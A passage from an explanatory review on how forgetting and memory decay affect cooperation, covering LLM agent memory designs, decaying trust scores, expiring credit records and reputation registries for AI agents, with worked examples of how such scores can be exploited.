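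*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a note can outweigh an accurate log, although the experiment involves tools instead of partners. In 256 invented tasks, an agent chose between a tool that had worked 80 to 93 percent of the time and one that had worked 50 to 70 percent of the time. The better tool had just failed by chance, and a model had written a lesson from that failure. A fresh session of the same model then saw the whole log, the latest result and the lesson before choosing. Averaged over 11 models, the agent chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

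Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. For agent B, a comparable note would be a warning about A, written just after the accident in round 51 and stored next to a log of 50 cooperative rounds.

The lesson had almost no effect when the latest result was a success. Models then chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time. If notes about partners work similarly, a grudge recorded in an agent's notes could have no effect until the partner's next accident.

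Nakayashiki also found ways to weaken the effect. It was 18 percentage points when the log contained no explanation of how failures arose, but 4 points when it included a description of them as independent, one-off events. A similar hint about mistakes made GPT-4 more forgiving in the experiments by Akata and colleagues. Changing the instruction for writing lessons also helped. Choices of the worse tool fell from 11.6 to 7.5 percent when the writer was asked to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1 percent with a neutral instruction that allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change.

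Notes can cause more trouble when an agent keeps adding to them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write conclusions into a store, never delete any, and later read them back. False conclusions can fill almost the entire store because the agents copy them into new entries. This happened in 85 percent of cases with frontier models, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

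In the simulated medical consultations of *Ask WhAI* (2025), early entries in a patient's record strongly influenced later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those entries reduced the effect. A note's apparent author may also matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that language models tend to stick to their own earlier answers despite contrary evidence, but not when the prompt attributes the same answer to another model. A designer could test whether an agent gives up a grudge more easily when its notes are attributed to another agent.

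### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives a language model a record that fades with age and then tests the model with both a partner worth forgiving and one that isn't. Parts of such an experiment already exist. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* reverses 10 percent of moves at random and includes a deceptive agent, which promised cooperation in 89 percent of the rounds in which it defected, but the paper does not vary memory. Researchers could also extend the made-up histories of Ufeoshi and colleagues by placing a single defection one, ten or fifty rounds back in an otherwise identical record, to measure how forgiveness changes with the age of the offense.

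A full experiment would compare a complete log, a window of recent rounds and a log in which old rounds appear less and less often. Replacing missing rounds with neutral text of the same length would keep the prompt length constant without inventing any cooperation. A fourth condition would pair the complete log with a reminder that moves sometimes go wrong. If the reminder restores cooperation as well as the fading log does, the agent doesn't need to forget in order to cooperate again. Clearing the log and the agent's notes separately would show which of them preserves a grudge.

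Each version would have to face at least three partners, all of which occasionally make a move by accident. One would be a copy of the agent. Another would defect for 20 rounds and then cooperate for the rest of the game, to test whether the agent accepts a reformed partner. The third would be an exploiter that defects, cooperates until the agent cooperates again, and then defects again. If the exploiter scores higher on average than it would by cooperating steadily, the agent forgets too readily.

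Fading need not make exploitation profitable. Like generous tit-for-tat at its safe limit, the agent has to make an average of two retaliations for every three defections, but it can spread them over many rounds. If its chance of retaliating falls by a tenth each round, a starting chance of about 7 percent is enough, because the chances over all rounds add up to ten times the first. This assumes a patient partner and no further accidents. The experiment would also have to measure whether a language model's retaliation follows such a regular pattern.

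It would also need many more games than the existing studies. Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B in the Traveler's Dilemma. With that much variation, an average over three games has a standard error of about 27 points, and reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 87 games for every combination of model, record and partner.

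## How decay is built into agent memory systems

Agents whose memories fade already exist, but their developers built them for efficiency rather than forgiveness. An agent that runs for weeks collects more records than fit in a prompt, and old entries can crowd out useful ones. Many developers have borrowed from the psychology of forgetting by letting ordinary details fade and preserving whatever is important or often used. An old betrayal may well be both important and often used, so these systems could preserve it.

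### A score for every memory

Many of these designs build on Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a simulated village with characters run by ChatGPT. Each character has a complete log of its observations, written as plain sentences. Before the character acts, the program scores every entry on three things:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry.
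- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10, which the language model gives when the entry first goes into the log. The instructions give brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10.
- Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation.

The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weights, and puts as many of the top entries in the prompt as will fit. The program never deletes entries from the log, so decay only affects which entries it retrieves. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. *GATSim* (2025), for example, applies a version of it to simulated city travelers.

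Suppose agent B has two memories of A, both highly relevant when A returns, and has retrieved neither since it was formed:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal, 200 hours old | 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.17 |
| Routine exchange, 24 hours old | 0.995²⁴ = 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.99 |

The betrayal ranks higher although it is eight times as old. Its score would drop below 1.99 only after about 335 hours, or two weeks, without retrieval. By then the routine exchange's score would have fallen too, so it never overtakes the betrayal. Even with a recency of zero, the betrayal scores 1.8, more than a similar exchange scores after about three days without retrieval.

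These sums use recency without rescaling it, which makes little difference if the log also contains much older entries. But if the betrayal has gone longest without retrieval, rescaling sets its recency to 0. The exchange then scores higher, 1.92 to 1.80, assuming the log contains a brand-new entry. The same betrayal can therefore rank differently in a young agent's log than in an old agent's.

This result comes mostly from the importance rating. A betrayal is more like a breakup than like brushing teeth, while each of the 50 cooperative rounds would probably count as routine. The model also rates each event only once. If B later learns that a fault caused A's defection, the log stores the explanation as a separate entry and the defection's rating stays at 0.9.

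Importance ratings also determine when the characters draw conclusions. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program prompts the model for general insights and saves them as new entries. An insight such as "A is unreliable" would be rated and decay separately from the original event. It could stay prominent after the event had faded, like the reflections in the experiments by Monoli and colleagues.

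### Each meeting restarts the clock

Recency counts from the last retrieval, so putting the betrayal in B's prompt returns its score to 2.8. This is most likely when A returns, which makes memories of A relevant. A new routine exchange scores 2.1, and the betrayal stays above that for 240 hours, or ten days. Unless A and B go more than ten days without meeting, the betrayal will therefore outrank every equally relevant routine exchange, however many years pass.

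Retrieval also renews memories of cooperation, so a prompt with enough room would contain both, and B could still choose to cooperate.

In some systems, recall also slows later forgetting. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, adapted the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus for a companion chatbot:

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

*R* is how much of a memory remains, *t* is the time since its last recall, and *S* is its strength. Strength starts at 1, and every recall adds 1 to *S* and sets *t* back to zero. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the same rule, counts time in days, and deletes a memory when *R* falls below a threshold. With time in days, the rule gives these values:

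| Recalls so far | Strength | Time to fade by half | Left after a week without recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 days | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 days | 3% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 days | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 6.9 days | 50% |

A betrayal that B has recalled nine times fades ten times as slowly as one it has never recalled. The formula also uses a single quantity for the whole memory, so the feeling can't fade while the facts remain.

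A memory can even gain strength when the conversation is about something else. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store conversations as a network in which people, events and preferences are nodes joined by links. When a question mentions someone, the program finds the matching node, follows links up to two steps away, and marks every node it visits as accessed. A question about A's birthday could therefore renew the memory of A's betrayal. The program periodically deletes nodes that score below 0.10 on this formula:

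0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × newness

Recency halves every 90 days after a memory is last accessed, frequency depends on how many times it has been accessed, and centrality depends on how many links it has. Only newness is measured from when the memory was created. Recency alone is enough to protect a memory for about 163 days after each access.

New events can also strengthen old memories. *MASS* (2026), a system for simulating social behavior, rates memories from 10 to 100 before any boosts. An old memory gains 8 to 15 points whenever a new one is at least 70 percent similar in meaning. A second defection by A would strengthen B's memory of the first, which is reasonable if the two form a pattern. But a cooperative meeting could also strengthen it if the descriptions are similar enough.

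### What counts as important

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, divide memories into a slow-fading layer and a fast-fading one. A memory's strength after *t* days is

*v*(*t*) = *v*(0) × exp(−*λt*^*β*),

where *β* is 0.8 in the slow layer and 1.2 in the fast one, and *λ* shrinks as importance grows. Before importance slows the decay, the half-life is about 11 days in the slow layer and 5 in the fast one. Importance depends on relevance to the recent conversation, frequency of access and recency, not on how upsetting the event was. A betrayal therefore gets no special treatment at first, but a partner who keeps coming back can make it important.

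FadeMem also lets new information weaken old memories. When two memories are similar, a language model classifies their relationship, and if they contradict each other, the system weakens the older one. "A is reliable" contradicts "A is unreliable", so later good conduct could weaken an old judgment that A is unreliable. But "A cooperated in round 60" doesn't contradict "A defected in round 51", because both can be true, so the system would reduce the older entry's importance only for being redundant. It can also merge related memories from the same period into one that fades more slowly, so two defections close together could leave a more durable memory than either one alone.

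In other designs, emotion makes a memory last longer. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory's strength grows with its importance, number of accesses and emotional salience, so a distressing event fades more slowly than a neutral one. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) include emotion in the general retention formula in *FSFM*, but not in the score they tested.

### One formula, two clocks

With ordinary exponential decay, a memory loses the same proportion of its weight every hour. Weibull decay, named after a statistical distribution, allows the speed to change with age:

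*w* = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*)

Here *η* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. If *κ* is 1, the decay is exponential, and if it is below 1, the weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *LiCoMemory* (2025) uses a *κ* of 0.1 and sets *η* to the median age of the memories it has retrieved for a question:

| Age of the memory | Weight with *κ* = 0.1 | Weight with *κ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
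| One hundredth of the median | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| One tenth of the median | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| The median | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ten times the median | 0.28 | 0.00005 |
| A hundred times the median | 0.20 | Practically 0 |

With *κ* = 0.1, each tenfold increase in age lowers the weight by about 0.08. This decay is close to the logarithmic curve that McCullough and colleagues found for human forgiveness, although LiCoMemory's developers chose the value for answering questions. It is too slow for an agent that should eventually get over an offense, because a very old offense keeps more than half the weight of one of median age.

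LiCoMemory counts *t* from the date attached to the information, so retrieval doesn't reset it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but counts *t* from the last successful retrieval. B's memory of A's defection would therefore decay steadily in LiCoMemory however often B retrieved it, whereas under the second rule the decay would restart each time a reunion with A brought the defection to mind.

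### What the tests measured

None of the tests of these systems measured whether an agent cooperates again after a defection:

| System | Tested on | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A simulated village | Characters spread news, remembered each other and met for a party |
| Zhong and colleagues | 194 questions about ten days of simulated chats | The chatbot could recall earlier conversations |
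| Wei and colleagues | 30 simulated days and two sets of dialogues | 82% of critical facts kept, using 55% of the storage |
| Gu and colleagues | About 878,000 customer-service records | Faster retrieval, and no harmful content kept |
| Rusu and colleagues | 500 questions about long conversations | 9.8% of nodes deleted, with no significant loss of accuracy |
| *LiCoMemory* | 2,486 questions about long conversations | Higher accuracy than the systems it was compared with |
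| *MASS* | Simulated conflict over resources | Moderate forgetting matched theory best |
| Lam and colleagues | No experiments | – |

The village party required coordination, but none of the characters had anything to gain by defecting. Most of the other tests reward correct recall, so an agent would lose no points for holding on to an old grievance. Their questions about facts that have changed come closest to testing forgiveness, because answering them resembles noticing that a partner has reformed. LiCoMemory answered 80.8 percent of these questions correctly with its time weighting and 51.9 percent without it. Liu and colleagues measured cooperation, but with history windows instead of decay.

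*MASS* is the most relevant to conflict. Its agents fight over resources or cooperate in a world without a government. Changing the probability of forgetting by 10 percent made little difference, while forgetting everything or nothing made the results fit political theory much worse. But a better fit with theory doesn't mean the agents fought less.

Some of the evidence for efficiency is also weak. Gu and colleagues report a 30 percent saving in storage, but they capped their system at 70 percent of capacity. In the data from one province, it kept 70.4 percent of the records they classified as important and 99.99 percent of those classified as generic or low-quality, which is the reverse of what selective forgetting should do. Rusu and colleagues didn't compare their method with deleting the same number of nodes at random, so their result doesn't show that the formula picks the right nodes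 to delete. The embedded companion's developers never simulated the passage of time, so its forgetting rule had no effect on their tests.

Not all existing memory tools include forgetting. At the end of the 30-day simulation by Wei and colleagues, Mem0 and LangChain's memory component still used all of their storage. Modern coding agents often use memory files, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* counts among the descendants of the village design. A line in an ordinary text file stays until a person or the agent edits it. None of these papers examines whether the saved memories of consumer assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude expire.

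### How a grudge could fade

A designer who wanted old offenses to fade could start by measuring decay from the event. In the scoring scheme of Park and colleagues, frequent meetings would then no longer keep the betrayal's recency score high, and the betrayal would rank below a new routine exchange after 240 hours. But its importance and relevance would still contribute 1.8 points indefinitely, because the scheme adds the three scores. LiCoMemory multiplies relevance by the time weight instead, so age reduces the whole score. Its tests support this approach for answering questions, though not for dealing with partners.

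Another option is to lower a memory's importance after the partner has repaired the damage. Reducing the betrayal's importance from 0.9 to 0.3 would cut its score from 2.17 to 1.57, well below the routine exchange's score. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the nearest existing design. When the model uses a memory in an answer, the system raises the memory's weight if the user approves and lowers it if the user objects.

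That rule is meant to catch outdated facts. It would work badly in a quarrel, because an offender could weaken an accurate memory just by disputing it. Weakening the memory only after a run of cooperative rounds would be safer, since the offender would have to give up the gains from defecting. Lowering a memory's importance after repair is still a proposal, because none of these studies tests it with a partner that has defected.

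A system could also keep the fact and reduce only its emotional weight, much as people do when they forgive. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad et al., 2026) stores each significant event as two linked entries, one for what happened and one for how the agent interpreted it emotionally. The emotional entry has a salience between 0 and 1. In a simulated family quarrel over an unpaid electricity bill, the salience of one character's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52 after a prompt to reflect on the conflict. Her husband's barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.64. The paper presents this single run only as an illustration.

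Their controlled experiment instead tested whether emotional salience makes painful memories easier to retrieve. In three scenarios, including one about a friend who had shared a secret, the system retrieved an average of 9.3 out of ten memories critical to the conflict, compared with five when it ranked memories by meaning alone. Human raters found no significant difference in the quality of the responses. The researchers recommend limiting repeated retrieval and letting unsupported salience decay, but they did not test either measure.

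In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fading feelings more thoroughly. Their characters' moods have a half-life of 120 minutes, so a mood falls to less than 2 percent of its original strength over a 12-hour simulation unless something renews it. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) instead lowers an emotion's intensity in steps of 0.15 until it reaches a minimum.

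In Sentipolis, however, each memory records the emotion that came with it, and retrieving the memory can influence how the program describes the character's current mood. Fu and colleagues wanted to prevent "emotional amnesia", in which characters argue and then behave as if nothing had happened. They found that decay made the characters more believable and improved their communication. They also found highly reciprocal relationships, meaning that ties ran in both directions, but this doesn't show that characters made peace after a betrayal.

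Lam and colleagues propose combining a working memory that fades with a permanent log. They worry that repeated summarizing exaggerates what an agent knows. In their example, a user who likes mildly spicy food becomes, after several rewrites, someone who loves very spicy food. In the same way, "A defected once in 51 rounds" could turn into "A can't be trusted". Their system would regularly check its summaries against the log and correct them. If that worked for memories of partners, the corrections would keep the agent from holding a grudge against A out of proportion to the offense.

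## Trust scores and credit files that expire, and how they are exploited

An agent can track a partner's reliability with a single running score that gives old evidence less weight at each update, so it needs no log of past moves and no text to summarize. Credit files on people contain separate entries, but US law requires bankruptcies to be removed from them after a set period. In both kinds of system, unlike in the tests of agent memory, some participants gain when others forget what they did.

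### The forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online markets, where strangers trade and can seldom take each other to court. After each transaction, the two sides rate each other. If a participant has *r* units of positive feedback and *s* units of negative feedback, the system estimates the probability of good conduct next time as

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

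A newcomer with no feedback starts with a score of 0.5, and a participant with seven good ratings and one bad one has a score of 0.8. Turker and Bingol's agents rated their partners with the same formula.

The formula gives a rating from last year as much weight as one from yesterday. This makes sense only if participants never change, and the basic model does assume a fixed probability of good conduct for each of them, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor *λ*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies old evidence at each update:

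new *r* = *λ* × old *r* + latest positive feedback.

The same rule applies to *s*. If *λ* is 1, the system forgets nothing, and if it is 0, only the latest rating counts. The system needs to store only two numbers for each participant, so it can discard the individual ratings.

As an illustration, Jøsang and Ismail take a participant who receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. They convert the probability into a rating between −1 and 1, where 0 is neutral. Their formulas give these results:

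| *λ* | Rating after 25 good | After the first bad one | After 25 bad | Bad ratings needed to fall below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.72 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

With more forgetting, the rating reacts faster but stays closer to neutral, because it reflects less evidence. Even with a perfect record, the rating can't exceed 1/(3 − 2*λ*), which is 0.83 when *λ* is 0.9.

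### One defection in seven

Suppose that agent B rates A with a simpler score:

score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest move,

where a cooperative move counts as 1 and a defection as 0. The beta formula reduces to this over a long history if *λ* is 0.9 and we leave out the added 1 and 2. B trusts A, and therefore cooperates, as long as the score is at least 0.8. After 50 rounds of cooperation, A's score is about 0.99. The accident in round 51 lowers it to 0.90, so B doesn't retaliate and no quarrel starts.

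A can also exploit this tolerance. If it repeatedly cooperates six times and then defects once, its score cycles between 0.81 and 0.90, and B never stops trusting it. With the conventional payoffs, A averages 3.29 points per round and B averages 2.57, compared with 3 each for steady cooperation. If A defected every sixth round instead, its score would dip to 0.79, B would defect for one round, and A's average would fall to 2.83.

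It would be natural to blame forgetting for this, but B would be easier to exploit if it forgot nothing. Suppose that B uses the share of cooperative moves in A's entire history instead, with the same threshold of 0.8:

| | Fading score | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest steady rate of defection that keeps B's trust | One round in seven | One round in five |
| Defections in a row that keep B's trust, after 1,000 good rounds | 2 | 250 |
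| Good rounds needed to regain trust after starting with 250 defections | 16 | 1,000 |

Decay makes B quicker to forgive, and it also prevents A from relying on old good conduct. After 1,000 rounds of good conduct, A could defect 250 times in a row under a lifetime average, gaining 500 extra points, but only twice in a row under the fading score, gaining 4.

Letting old ratings fade doesn't protect against someone who needs to cheat only once. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

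The beta system can make this kind of fraud harder by giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. Suppose that each small sale counts for a tenth of a full rating and *λ* is 0.9. The score of a seller who makes only small sales then never rises above 0.67, no matter how many honest sales they make. If every sale had full weight, the same seller's score would approach 0.92.

Decay also makes a score depend more on luck. If 10 percent of an honest partner's moves go wrong by accident, its lifetime average settles at 0.9. Its fading score also averages 0.9, but with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the score sometimes drops below 0.8 and B retaliates for accidents.

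### Slower forgetting for bad conduct

In an on-off attack, an agent deliberately alternates between good and bad conduct. Yan Sun and colleagues analyzed the attack in 2006 and proposed that trust systems should forget bad conduct more slowly than good.

Suppose that B keeps the factor of 0.9 for cooperative moves, uses 0.98 for defections, and takes *r*/(*r* + *s*) as the score. A can now defect at most once every 30 rounds without losing B's trust, which reduces A's extra profit from 0.29 to 0.07 points per round. After a long good record, two accidents in a row still do no harm. But a partner that has defected for a very long time and then reforms needs 149 good rounds to regain B's trust, compared with 16 before.

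B could also stop using a threshold. As long as A's score stays at 0.8 or above, defecting costs A nothing. B could instead respond to every change in the score by cooperating with probability

1/3 + 2/3 × score.

A single defection would then lower B's chance of cooperating by 6.7 percentage points in the next round, and by a little less in each round after that. Over time these reductions add up to two thirds of a retaliation, so a patient partner loses 2 points, as much as it gained by defecting. B would still forgive gradually, but defecting one round in seven would no longer gain the partner anything. If both agents used this rule, an accidental defection would lead to two retaliations on average, as it does under generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of one third.

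### Bankruptcies that disappear after ten years

In the United States, credit bureaus collect information about borrowers and sell it to lenders. The law makes them stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years and most other bad marks after seven. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, studied how lenders react when a bankruptcy disappears from a borrower's file. The removal date depends only on how long ago the bankruptcy happened, so a sudden change in people's credit at that point probably comes from the removal rather than a change in their circumstances.

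The main sample included about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file and 20,000 without one. Musto ranked the first group's credit scores against the second's. The highest-ranked bankrupts, between the 40th and 50th percentiles, moved up by 19 percentile points on average in the year the bankruptcy left their files. The table shows how much bank-card credit people gained in that year and the next, beyond the usual trend.

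| Percentile before removal | Extra cards, year 10 | Extra cards, year 11 | Extra credit limit, year 10 | Extra credit limit, year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 | −0.01 | 0.06 | $40 | $361 |
| 17 to 33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | $1,066 | $1,627 |
| 33 to 50 | 0.24 | 0.44 | $1,796 | $116 |

None of the changes in the lowest group is statistically significant, and neither is the $116 figure, which comes from only 60 people. Removing an old bankruptcy thus helped people whose files were otherwise decent but made little difference for people whose files had other problems.

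The boost to people's credit scores from a bankruptcy's removal disappeared within about a year. After 18 months, their scores were lower than their scores before the removal had predicted. In the larger sample, people whose bankruptcy had disappeared from their credit files by April 1996 owed $8,208 more in September 1997 than their earlier debts and scores predicted. They were also more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment. In what Musto describes as "market efficiency in reverse", they had gained access to credit, and lenders had taken on a risk that they could no longer see.

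Anyone who borrows more can fall behind without planning to, so the late payments don't show that these people set out to exploit lenders. Some of the late payments may have been calculated, because after two years the extra ones were more common in states that let defaulters keep more of their property. But that comparison included only 96 people who had had a bankruptcy entry removed.

The law limits what credit bureaus can report but does not restrict lenders' use of their own records. Musto notes that a card company appears to be free to turn someone down because of a bankruptcy that is too old for bureaus to report, if the company recorded it itself. Removing a bankruptcy from credit files is therefore most likely to benefit people who apply to lenders they have never harmed.

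These results also bear on Bhaskar and Thomas's lending model, in which punishment unravels because borrowers whose default is about to expire are as likely to repay as anyone else. In Musto's data, punishment does not unravel completely. People with decent files were already gaining credit in the years before their bankruptcy was removed, but their gains rose above that trend once it disappeared, so lenders had still been holding it against them. The likely reason is that an old bankruptcy still predicts trouble after nine years, which gives lenders their own reason to be cautious.

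### Who pays when a record disappears

When lenders can't see who has defaulted, they may become more cautious with people who never have. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6 percent.

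As a result, credit among people who had never had a public record shifted from parts of the market where such records had been common to parts where they had been rare, which left some of these people worse off. Lenders had apparently begun to judge people by the records of others like them.

Andres Liberman and colleagues studied a larger deletion in Chile, where in 2012 credit bureaus had to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people. Borrowing rose among people who now looked less risky to lenders and fell among those who now looked riskier. The second group was mostly people without defaults, especially poorer people with short credit histories, because lenders could no longer tell them apart from defaulters. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent.

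Evidence about jobs is mixed. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* finds that removing bankruptcies from US credit reports led to much higher credit limits and more borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. The removed bankruptcies still predicted credit problems but not how people would fare at work, so lenders lost useful information and employers did not.

In Sweden, by contrast, Bos and Liberman found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that people whose defaults disappeared from their credit files earlier were more likely to have a job and earned more. They add that the threat of losing work may encourage borrowers to repay, which would help sustain lending without collateral. Earlier removal benefits people who have already defaulted, but if it weakens repayment, lenders and future borrowers would bear the cost.

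J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied people in Michigan who had a criminal conviction expunged, which hides it from the public. Within a year, their wages were more than 20 percent higher than expected from their earlier wage trend, and few of them committed new crimes. But Michigan made people wait five years and then apply to a judge, and only 6.5 percent of those eligible obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. People who apply may be unusually motivated or about to look for work, so making every old conviction expire automatically might not bring the same benefits.

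Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi developed a model of when forgetting defaults makes society better off. Entrepreneurs repeatedly borrow for risky projects, and lenders can't see how reliable the entrepreneurs are or how hard they work. Forgetting defaults weakens the incentive to avoid a first default, but it also restores the reputation of entrepreneurs who have already defaulted, which gives them a reason to work hard to protect it. This benefit can outweigh the weaker initial incentive if entrepreneurs care enough about the future and low effort is not too wasteful. No lender would choose on its own to forget a default, so the law has to require it.

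### Permanent feedback on replaceable agents

AI agents that trade with strangers now have public records too. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared databases without a central operator. The registries opened in January 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026), a paper from October, still describes the standard as a proposal. By mid-May, they contained more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 items of feedback on three blockchains, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

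Feedback in these registries does not expire. A reviewer can revoke an item, but it stays in place, marked as revoked. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of all unrevoked items, whatever their age. The registry stores no dates with the scores, but the blockchain's history shows when each one arrived, so an outside scoring service could apply a forgetting factor. An earlier text of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, includes an expiry date, but only for a client's permission to leave feedback.

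The standard leaves some room for forgiveness. Anyone can reply to a complaint, for example to show that the agent gave a refund. Reviewers can also revoke a complaint, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports no revocations among 980 items of feedback on the first 10,000 agents. Quicknode, which computes its own scores from the registries, drops revoked items from the main score but still counts them toward a separate measure of reliability.

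On paper, then, AI agents face a stricter rule than people who have gone bankrupt, but an agent's owner can escape a bad record by registering the agent again. One owner can register many agents at once, and Xiong and colleagues found up to 182 registered in a single transaction. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's own agent, which is on three blockchains with three identities, three separate scores and nothing on any blockchain to connect them.

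An agent's new owner also takes over any good reputation the previous owner earned, because each identity is a transferable token and feedback is tied to the agent's number, which stays the same. Liu counted 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks. These don't show that anyone was buying reputations, since some platforms register agents in bulk and then transfer them to users.

An owner can even raise a bad average without the agent behaving any better. The registry does not limit ratings to 100, so an agent with nine ratings that average 40 can reach 90 with one more rating of 540. If 100 were the maximum, it would need 45 perfect ratings. At the median price that Xiong and colleagues report for Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, those 45 ratings would cost about 12 cents. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by rating from a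 new account.

The same weakness lets attackers damage good records. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. An honest agent therefore has no protection against a false accusation, which never expires.

More than 98 percent of feedback included no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also flagged reviewers as probably coordinated if their accounts got their first funds from the same source. This applied to 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. The true shares of coordinated reviewers may be lower, because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. Without the flagged feedback, 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base would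 have no ratings.

Jøsang and Ismail had already proposed a partial remedy, in which a reviewer's reputation determines how much their feedback counts. Feedback from a new account then has no effect, so opening more accounts doesn't help. But some reviewers need a reputation from the start, or nobody could earn one. *AgentValve* proposes limiting the total trust that honest agents extend to any part of a network, so that adding fake identities there does not increase that total.

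### What makes forgetting exploitable

An exploiter that can replace its identity doesn't need to wait for a record to expire. Jøsang and Ismail recognized this problem but didn't solve it, and their system assumes that nobody can change identity. B can still discourage A from changing identity by giving strangers a low starting score. If strangers start at zero, A has to cooperate for 16 rounds under a new name before B trusts it, compared with nine rounds if they start at 0.5. If they start at 0.8 or higher, A can defect, register again and defect again without ever losing B's trust.

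A low starting score can make it better for A to keep its old identity. If A defects three times in a row after a long good record, it loses B's trust but needs only three good rounds to regain it, far fewer than it would need under a new name. But honest newcomers also have to go through the longer trial, and B may lose good partners that aren't willing to.

Keeping the rule secret would not protect B for long. A could gradually defect more often until B reacted. A would then know that one defection in six is too many, and B would distrust it for only one round.

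The expiry date of a bankruptcy record is public. Musto suggests, but did not measure, two opposite effects this could have on people. Some may handle credit carefully for years so that their file looks good once the bankruptcy disappears. Others may file for bankruptcy more readily because they know the record won't last.

It also matters whether an offender has to behave well before the offense stops counting. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor applies each time new feedback arrives, so a partner with a bad score can't improve it by staying away. If a designer applied the factor once a day instead, old evidence would lose weight even if the partner did nothing, and the score of a partner that had always defected would drift back to 0.5, the score a newcomer starts with.

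Bankruptcies also drop off credit files after a set time regardless of conduct, but the people who gained much credit from this had otherwise decent files, so in practice lenders still required some good conduct. Removal nevertheless harmed lenders, because people whose entries were removed later fell behind on payments more often than their earlier scores predicted. In the ERC-8004 registries, an agent can start again under a new identity without any good conduct. The registries' permanent feedback may therefore deter defection less than a fading score tied to an identity that agents cannot change.
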